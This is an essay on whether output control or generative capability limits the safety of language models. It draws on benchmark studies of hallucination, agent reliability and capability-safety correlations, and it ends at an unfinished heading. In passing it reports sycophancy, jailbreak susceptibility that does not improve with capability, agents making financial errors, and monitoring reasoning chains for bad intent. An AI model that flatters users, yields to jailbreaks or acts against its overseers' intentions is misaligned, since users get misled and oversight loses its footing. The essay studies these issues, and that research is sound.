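# Output control or generative capability: which limits the safety of language models?

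## What does it mean for one constraint to bind?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the open internet, until it predicts well what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token it knows. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred rounds. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text $X$ as the product of these steps:

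$$P(X) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. Newer "reasoning" models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, but they also produce those steps one token at a time.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true or could hurt somebody. In *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023) describe models as good at replicating patterns but with "no built-in way to verify" the result. Safety therefore has to come from generative capability or output control. Generative capability is how well a model can produce correct, useful text, code or actions when nothing holds it back. The model may have learned enough that the likely continuation is also the correct and sensible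 one. Output control here means anything that limits which of a model's possible outputs reach the user or the world, and it can hold back bad continuations.

Developers can apply output control at several points, starting with training. After pre-training on internet text, they can fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers use its scores to train the first model to give answers that people would rank highly. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces most of the human ranking with a written list of principles and a model that evaluates and revises answers against them. This training is why a model will decline some requests without outside prompting.

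Developers can next intervene at decoding, when the software picks each token, by shifting the probabilities without changing the trained model. Safety classifiers, usually smaller models, flag harmful requests on the way in or harmful answers on the way out. The system can route a flagged request to a less capable model, and the company can decide who gets access to its strongest model. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists limiting a system to trusted users among the options when risks grow too large. Ji and colleagues also count edits to the pre-training data as a control technique, though such edits remove a capability from the model instead of holding it back.

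All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, users can run it without the filters. Ji and colleagues also cite research in which further fine-tuning undermined the safeguards trained into a model, even when users didn't intend it.

### The case for control

The strongest version of the view that control is the limit holds that models now answer ordinary questions well enough that more skill would remove few harms. On this view, the remaining harms come from things a model does too well, such as explaining a dangerous procedure correctly, and a more skilful model would make them worse. Further effort should therefore go into controlling the model's output.

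The oldest part of this argument had little to do with danger. It comes from research on controllable text generation, which looks for ways to make a model write on a given topic or in a given tone. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, called the generation abilities of large models promising and complained that "users cannot easily control particular aspects of the generated text". Their remedy was to train a model of 1.63 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to respond to codes for style and content. Three months later Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, credited large models with "unparalleled generation capabilities" and described control as difficult without costly retraining. They proposed to skip the retraining:

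$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The left side is what the user wants, a text $x$ with some attribute $a$, say a positive tone. The right side splits this into the language model $p(x)$ and a small classifier $p(a \mid x)$ that estimates how likely a text is to have the attribute. At each token, the method measures how well the text so far fits the attribute, adjusts the model's internal record of that text to improve the fit (three to ten times, in practice), and then draws the next token from the recomputed probabilities. The language model was the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The classifier was either a list of words or a single learned layer with 100,000 times fewer parameters than the model.

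This illustrates the control view, with a large generator that is already trained and a small controller that still has to be built. But the two were less separate than the equation suggests, because the controller depended on the generator for fluency. Left unchecked, the controller's nudges made the text unnatural, so Dathathri and colleagues added two terms that pull the output back towards what the unmodified model would have written.

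The pattern held as models grew. In *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2022) treated diverse and fluent text as standard and called control a "challenging new research hotspot". Wang and Demberg (2024) wrote in *RSA-Control* that control "remains a formidable challenge" despite the advances in generation. Liang and colleagues went furthest and described control as "orthogonal" to a model's knowledge and reasoning, which would mean that progress on one does not change the other. This is easy to accept for their examples, sentiment and style, since a model can state the same fact cheerfully or gloomily. It fits safety, which they also list as an attribute, much less well, because whether a reply about a drug dose does harm depends largely on whether the dose is right.

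The CSET primer of December 2023 presented the control problem to policymakers as a safety problem. Ji and colleagues judged the available techniques to be "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". For example, a model that its developer has stopped from producing violent content may also be unable to describe the plot of an R-rated film. They also noted that researchers were developing controls while trying to keep up with the capabilities that the controls are for. Developers have since written in similar terms. OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in April 2025, partly, it said, because safeguarding stronger models "will require more planning and coordination". In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further in *An Alien Mind* and expected AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence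 in monitoring", by which he meant mainly reading a model's chain of reasoning for signs of bad intent. This is close to the control view, but it concerns what limits AI progress rather than what limits safety.

### The case for capability

Other statements, several from the same company, point the opposite way. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it "a false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, since the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. OpenAI added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase, which concedes that the two can advance at different rates. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI made it a principle to look for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. Its examples were AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws,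 the use of GPT-4 in moderation decisions, and the use of the reasoning model o1 to improve its own alignment, that is, how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. The company wrote that "it's not yet proven" whether this would carry over to superintelligent systems. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* stated the dependence more bluntly, saying the company believes it will need AI systems working alongside its researchers to make enough progress on alignment.

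Pachocki likewise described progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined with general AI progress." His examples were RLHF, which was key to training the early assistants, and the reading of reasoning chains, which became possible only once models reasoned in writing. Even within research on controllable generation, *Palette of Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point, that with a strong enough model, a user can put the desired attribute into the prompt and the text will conform to it. For an attribute like tone, capability then provides much of the control that Dathathri and colleagues had to add from outside.

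Greater capability could improve safety in two ways. A model may handle a request better because it understands it better, or it may help people build better safeguards, as when GPT-4 makes moderation decisions. In the second case, capability improves safety by improving output control. Evidence for either idea is easy to mistake for evidence for the other. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported that the company's newer models had behaved markedly better in audits than those released six months before. The newer models were also more capable, but the lesson he drew was that "simple interventions are very effective". He meant modest amounts of targeted training material, which are output control through training. He also regarded the alignment of models too capable for people to follow as unsolved.

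Fortune (2026) reported that some people expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help, to bring a breakthrough on alignment, but that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep pace with other capabilities.

### What "binding" means

Both camps are making a claim about priorities, which economists have fairly exact terms for. In an optimisation problem, a constraint binds if relaxing it slightly would improve the best attainable result. The improvement per unit of relaxation is the constraint's shadow price, usually written $\lambda$. A constraint with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. For example, a bakery with enough flour for 500 loaves but only enough oven time for 300 gains nothing from more flour.

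Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, used this idea to work out which reforms a struggling economy should attempt first. Such an economy has many distortions, gaps between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. If $\tau_j$ is the size of distortion $j$ and $u$ is average welfare, then

$$\frac{du}{d\tau_j} = -\lambda_j + \sum_i \lambda_i \frac{\partial(\mu^s_i - \mu^p_i)}{\partial \tau_j}$$

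The term $\lambda_j$ is the direct gain from shrinking distortion $j$ a little. The sum is the side effects on every other distorted activity $i$, where $\mu^s_i$ and $\mu^p_i$ are the activity's value to society and to private actors. Side effects can help or hurt, and occasionally they outweigh the direct gain. A country that cuts the tariff on an intermediate good while still protecting the finished product may be worse off, because the cut draws more production into an industry that was already too large. Since nobody can work out most of these interactions in advance, Hausmann and colleagues recommend reducing the distortion with the largest $\lambda_j$, which should bring "the biggest bang for the reform buck".

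The largest distortion does not necessarily have the largest $\lambda$. They note that removing even very high taxes on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks a reason to invest. Similarly, fixing a safety classifier that misses half of the bad requests in some category gains little if those requests can do little damage.

The binding constraint on the safety of language models is the factor whose improvement by one step would raise safety most, given the current state of the other factors. This definition ranks constraints, as does *Diagnosing human capital as a binding constraint to growth*, which treats the distortion with the highest estimated growth yield as the most binding. In textbook optimisation, by contrast, several constraints can bind at once. The ranking holds only for a particular time, because improving one factor enough will usually make another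 the binding constraint.

### Two kinds of harm

Ji and colleagues sort harmful outputs into inaccurate information, biased or toxic text, and outputs that serve malicious use. A coarser split, by whether the user meant well, is more useful for finding the binding constraint. The first group is errors on honest requests, such as a false answer to someone seeking health advice. Most biased or toxic text belongs here too, since the user rarely asked for it. The second group is help with harmful requests, such as those for a scam, a piece of malware or a biological weapon.

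The same changes affect the two kinds of harm in opposite ways. A more capable model gives the patient fewer wrong answers, but it also gives the attacker better ones. A refusal stops the attacker but also leaves the patient without an answer. OpenAI also distinguishes misalignment, a failure in which the model's behaviour departs from what its users or developers intended. Misalignment matters most for agents, which are models that take actions through tools, and it does not fit well into either kind of harm.

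### A worked example

Suppose a model receives $N$ honest requests and makes a harmful error on a fraction $e$ of them, at one unit of harm per error. It also receives $M$ harmful requests, each of which would do $s$ units of harm if answered, and its safeguards block a fraction $b$. Expected harm is then

$$H = N e + M s (1 - b)$$

Suppose $N$ = 1,000,000, $e$ = 0.001, $M$ = 100 and $b$ = 0.90. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A better model could halve $e$ to 0.0005, or a better safeguard could raise $b$ to 0.95.

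| Severity $s$ | Harm from errors | Harm from harmful requests | Saved by halving $e$ | Saved by raising $b$ to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 |

Even for the same system, whether a better safeguard or a better model prevents more damage depends on the kind of harm. If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times the damage of an ordinary error, the better safeguard prevents ten times as much damage as the better model. If it does only 10 times the damage, the better model prevents ten times as much as the better safeguard.

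Each step halves its own term (the share of harmful requests that get through, for example, falls from 10% to 5%), so the binding constraint is whichever term is larger. This result depends heavily on the choice of step. Per unit of $e$, the shadow price is $N$, or 1,000,000; per unit of $b$, it is $Ms$, or 100,000 when $s$ is 1,000. Taken alone, those figures favour the better model even in the row where the safeguard saves ten times as much, because they don't reflect that $e$ can fall by only 0.001. A serious comparison would also include the money or research time each step requires, and there is no reason to think that the two halvings require the same amount.

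Hausmann and colleagues argue that doctrinal disputes about development often stem from different guesses about which constraint binds. Something similar may be true here. A person who worries about bad medical advice and a person who worries about engineered pathogens can agree on $e$ and $b$ and still want opposite things, because they have different values of $s$ in mind. The value of $s$ is hard to determine because it should count only the damage that the model adds to what a user could have done anyway, and Ji and colleagues noted in 2023 that the comparison with information already on Google still needed research.

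The formula has no term for false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake. Suppose that raising $b$ to 0.95 blocks another 5,000 of the million harmless requests, and that each blocked request does a tenth of a unit of harm. This adds 500 units of harm. The change still reduces total harm substantially at a severity of 1,000, but it breaks even at 100 and increases total harm at 10. The formula also treats every harmful request as a separate event, although a determined person can try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% at $b$ = 0.90 and about 40% at $b$ = 0.95, so halving the misses reduces the number of people who succeed by less than half.

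The most serious omission is that $e$, $s$ and $b$ probably move together. A model that makes fewer mistakes for honest users is likely to help attackers more competently, which raises $s$. At a severity of 1,000, a 5% rise in $s$ adds 500 units of harm and cancels the gain from halving $e$, whereas at a severity of 10, $s$ would have to grow sixfold to do the same. Capability may also raise $b$, if a model that understands requests better is better at recognising the harmful ones. Hausmann and colleagues put these side effects in the second term of their equation, which they were willing to set aside when the direct gain was large. When harmful requests are as severe as in the bottom row of the table, that term can be as large as the direct gain from a better model, and its sign depends on whether $s$ or $b$ responds more strongly to capability.

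## Is generation quality largely solved?

The control view assumes that models already generate well enough. In the formula above, this means that $e$, the fraction of honest requests on which a model makes a harmful error, should by now be so small that halving it again would prevent little harm. No benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them) measures $e$ directly, because harm depends on what people do with the answers. Benchmarks measure how often a model succeeds, and a few also measure how it fails. The success rates support the assumption much better than the failure measurements do.

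### Tests that models have outgrown

The best evidence that generation quality is largely solved comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a Tier 4 score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's new model and called the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong models. Epoch AI corrected errors in the problem set between the two results, so some of the increase may come from these corrections.

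OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro's earlier result gives no sign that this access inflated its score, since the model did worse on those 28 problems (25%) than on the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (55%).

The second saturated test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, each with a different harness, the software that runs the model and controls what it carries over from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's announcement uses the higher figure.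 ARC Prize also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Still, 37 points of its score depended on how the harness managed its memory. Generative capability therefore depends partly on the whole system, and a user with a simpler setup may get considerably weaker performance.

Models have improved faster than expected on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of fields. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) recorded a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, still includes a refined 1,000-question edition in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which suggests that the best models still have room to improve.

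All of these tasks have answers that somebody can check. Most professional work doesn't, and comparisons with human professionals are less informative than one might hope. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page for a test of factual recall, also describes the company's other tests. In GDPval-AA, models carry out work tasks from 44 occupations, and judges compare the results in pairs without knowing which model produced which. This ranks the models only against each other, so a model can come first without producing work that a client would accept. FrontierCode 2.0 measures acceptability more directly, by marking a model's change to a software project on whether the maintainer would merge it. In a test of legal work, a document that contains a material falsehood gets no credit even if it meets every criterion, which suggests that work that looks competent is not reliably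 correct.

### Getting it right every time

A model with an average success rate of 80% might always solve the same four tasks in five, or it might fail a random fifth of its attempts. Users can work around the first kind of model by learning which tasks not to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested which kind current agents resemble more. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, involving web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in simulated customer service, where it issues refunds and changes bookings.

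The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and had each agent rate its own confidence after finishing. To measure how consistent the outcomes were, they gave each task a score of

$$c = (2p - 1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and then averaged the scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. It scores 0.36 if four of the five succeed and only 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails the same tasks therefore counts as consistent, which is deliberate, because it keeps consistency apart from accuracy.

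Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Even the newest models often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest may be because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most models handled tool timeouts and errors well, but many were still sensitive to a harmless rewording of the instructions. The most common violation on τ-bench was a financial error, such as refunding the wrong amount, which is the kind of harm to honest users that $e$ is meant to count.

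This evidence is limited because it comes from two benchmarks, and each agent ran in only one harness per benchmark. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the team used only the remaining 26. Dropping the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made the agents look less overconfident, because a model that solves a task correctly looks confidently mistaken if the answer key is wrong. Some of the unreliability in earlier results evidently came from faulty tests. A more basic objection is that an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, so enough accuracy would close the gap without any separate effort. That doesn't help much with the agents of 2026, which are well short of always succeeding.

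The gap matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it completes tasks of length $h_{50}$ half the time, its chance of completing a task of length $h$ is

$$P(h) = 2^{-h/h_{50}}$$

Setting $P(h)$ to 0.8 gives a length of about $0.32\,h_{50}$, and setting it to 0.99 gives about $0.014\,h_{50}$. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and long tasks aren't uniformly hard, so the true ratios have to be measured. Still, task length should fall as the required reliability rises, so headline figures for task length at 50% success are a poor guide to performance on work that nobody checks. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction. An agent that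 succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when somebody reviews its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Why models guess

Factual error is the most familiar failure on honest requests. Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, offered a two-stage explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A peer-reviewed successor in *Nature* extended it with experiments.

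Their first stage concerns pre-training. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and try to sort them. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model which sorts badly must also generate errors:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

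Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misclassifies as valid or invalid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The fraction is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates for each right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. Ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small.

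The result helps explain which errors to expect. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which let them learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those that appear often enough in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training, even if the data contain no errors. More capable models could reduce these errors by learning from more data, but some facts will always be rare.

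Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but benchmarks often discourage this. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers select models partly by these scores, so they tend to favor models that guess.

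The remedy is old and some school exams have used it, namely to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects to gain from answering if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, and the $pt$ on both sides cancels to leave $p > t$, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$, and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle value as 2.) The team also proposes stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

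Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the basic version, four leading models each answered every question twice, then judged whether their own two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the system gave no answer. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores, as plain accuracy minus the score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer.

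| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the four models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers. All four would still have dropped on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. When the questions stated how answers would be marked, a version of the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the system picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

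The most damaging result for the premise was that, without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, even though they had been given the marking scheme. They would have scored higher by declining every question. The tests date from February 2026, and newer models have since replaced these four. The questions also tested unaided recall, and a model with web search would look up many of the answers. But Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no findable answer, and on those a model scored on accuracy alone still gains by guessing.

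### Knowing more and erring less

Some of the change in marking that they asked for has happened. The main index of Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience among its nine tests, and AA-Omniscience deducts a point for each wrong answer. Its questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. Besides accuracy and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, from −100 to 100), the company publishes a hallucination rate:

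$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions it failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. When the test was introduced, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Only three models had a net score above zero. Some models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, had lower accuracy but hallucinated much less often.

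Both measures have improved quickly since then. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the highest accuracy for GPT-5.5, at 57%, and the lowest hallucination rate for Grok 4.20, at 17%. In version 1.1, from October 2026, the highest accuracy is 68% and the lowest hallucination rate is 4%. The new version also left out questions that had become too easy, so accuracy has probably improved by more than these figures suggest.

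The two records still belong to different models, however. Claude Fable 5.1 has the 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the 4%. The best net score, 54, belongs to a third model, Gemini 4 Carbon, whose hallucination rate is 11%. Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, which means that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or over two thirds of those it didn't get right. The same arithmetic gives Carbon about 59% right and under 5% wrong. (Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 with its default fallback, so a less capable model may have handled a few of the questions.)

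Which of these two is the better source of facts? It depends on how much a wrong answer costs:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Only the second row contains published scores. The others apply different penalties to the same answers, and both models might abstain more if told that the stakes were higher. Still, the ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about half the credit for a right one. Fable 5.1 is better for trivia, but the model with fewer correct answers is clearly safer for a drug dose, where a mistake does far more harm than a blank. The premise that generation quality is largely solved depends on measuring quality with a single figure, which hides this difference.

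### Is abstaining control or capability?

Saying "I don't know" looks like output control, because the model withholds an answer it could have given. But doing it well requires the model to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, which looks like a capability. A further result from Kalai and colleagues makes it possible to separate the two. They gave SimpleQA to two small OpenAI models, first without saying how the answers would be marked, and then with an instruction that rewarded only correct answers, so the models should always guess.

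| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, marking not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, marking not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first and third rows, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini. That one instruction made it answer nearly every question, so how readily a model abstains is a matter of output control, which developers or users can change.

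Letting GPT-5-mini skip questions was useful because it could partly distinguish the ones it would get right from the ones it would get wrong. When it had to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. The answers it had been withholding were thus right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for those it had volunteered. Skipping the same number of questions at random would have lost more than twice as many right answers.

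Researchers measure how well a model knows when it is right in two ways. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers in which it reports 70% confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A model needs discrimination to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. If it is right half the time and reports 50% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but any confidence threshold would accept either all of its answers or none. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent agents. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on the more open-ended tasks of GAIA, where some of the newest models discriminated less well than their predecessors.

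It isn't clear that scale alone will fix hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* disputes that avoiding hallucinations takes a larger model. That position has some merit, because a model with no information about a subject can decline every question on it, whereas a model with partial information has to determine which questions it can answer. Abstaining correctly may therefore get harder as models gain knowledge, until they have enough to need to abstain less often.

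The same two sources seem to disagree about whether hallucination is avoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs, while OpenAI holds that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can abstain. The conflict is probably smaller than it sounds, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as a mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which would seem to count even an honest "I don't know." A model that declines every question never states a falsehood, but it is useless. Developers can, however, reduce how many right answers a model must give up to avoid a given number of wrong ones.

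Generation quality is not largely solved for factual error, but better output control may still be the right next step for some models. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate means that it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of questions, so stricter abstention could remove very little harm. Its net score is below the top three, which implies that it gets fewer than half of the questions right. More knowledge would therefore make it more useful, but not much safer on this test. Fable 5.1 gives wrong answers to 22% of questions, so it has far more to gain from abstaining more often. Whether it could do so without losing many right answers depends on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which can't be determined from the published scores. A higher confidence threshold would be enough if its doubtful answers are mostly wrong. If they are a mixture of right and wrong,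 the threshold would remove many right answers too, and only a more capable model would do better.

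## Do models become safer as they become more capable?

More capable models tend to make fewer factual mistakes, which lowers $e$, the rate of harmful errors on honest requests. The harm formula also contains $b$, the share of harmful requests that safeguards block, and $s$, the damage each one does if the model answers it. If $b$ also rose with capability, improving generation would provide much of the remaining safety, and output control would need less separate effort. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing many unrelated models and by comparing sizes within one family. Neither comparison isolates the effect of capability, because larger and newer models have often had better safety training too.

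### Which safety scores follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks tracked general capability across 26 chat models of the time. They needed a single number for capability, so they took 12 benchmarks of mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects, and rescaled each to the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the 12 that separates the models most. The capability score of model $i$ is

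$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\, z_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. This one number captured 71% of the variation in the scores. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, for example, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by $C$ and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with $C$ about as strongly measures little that a capability benchmark would miss.

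| Group | What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Strong | Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Strong | Static robustness, against a fixed set of tricky texts (ANLI) | 0.82 |
| Weak | Bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Weak | Dynamic robustness, against jailbreaks (three sets) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
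| Negative | Not telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Negative | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (three fields) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study largely measured capability. A developer could raise those scores just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". But if the question is only whether models are getting safer, a strong correlation between capability and safety scores is good news, because the problem should shrink without special effort.

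The groups correspond fairly well to the terms of the harm formula. Truthfulness affects $e$, which improves with capability, although sycophancy counteracts this. Resistance to jailbreaks affects $b$, and it did not improve. The weapons benchmark relates to $s$, and its negative correlation with capability is nearly inevitable because it is a knowledge quiz on which right answers lower the safety score. It measures what a model could reveal but not whether the model would reveal it.

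The three correlations are all negative, which suggests that more capable models were easier to jailbreak. But only one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with 26 models requires a correlation larger than about 0.39 in either direction. The more cautious reading is that greater capability didn't make models harder to jailbreak.

The choice of metric can also decide the answer. Take calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

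$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1 - a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $a_c$ is its accuracy on answers given with that confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. The first part is therefore zero for both, but the second part is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the other. Since a lower Brier score is better, the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with accuracy at only 0.20.

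Newer studies use different benchmarks, so they do not strictly replicate the earlier work. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits agent safety benchmarks. Capability correlated with results on misalignment tests at −0.44 in an original set of 21 models and at 0.07 in 19 newer ones. Across all 40, the correlation was −0.16, with an uncertainty range that still included −0.44. Among models from the same organisation, which should differ less in how they were trained, the correlations between capability and safety averaged −0.14 for misalignment and 0.26 for jailbreaks, but only six organisations had enough models for this comparison. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

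Capability may affect safety even when the correlation between them is near zero, because "safety" may cover several different properties. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, model rankings agreed well across benchmarks of the same capability, but benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often had correlations near or below zero with one another. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from *Safetywashing* and found that, apart from the three jailbreak sets, many of the benchmarks that don't correlate with capability barely correlate with one another either. An average over different properties can hide gains in one and losses in another, so studies of a single behaviour are more informative.

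### Better plans and safer plans

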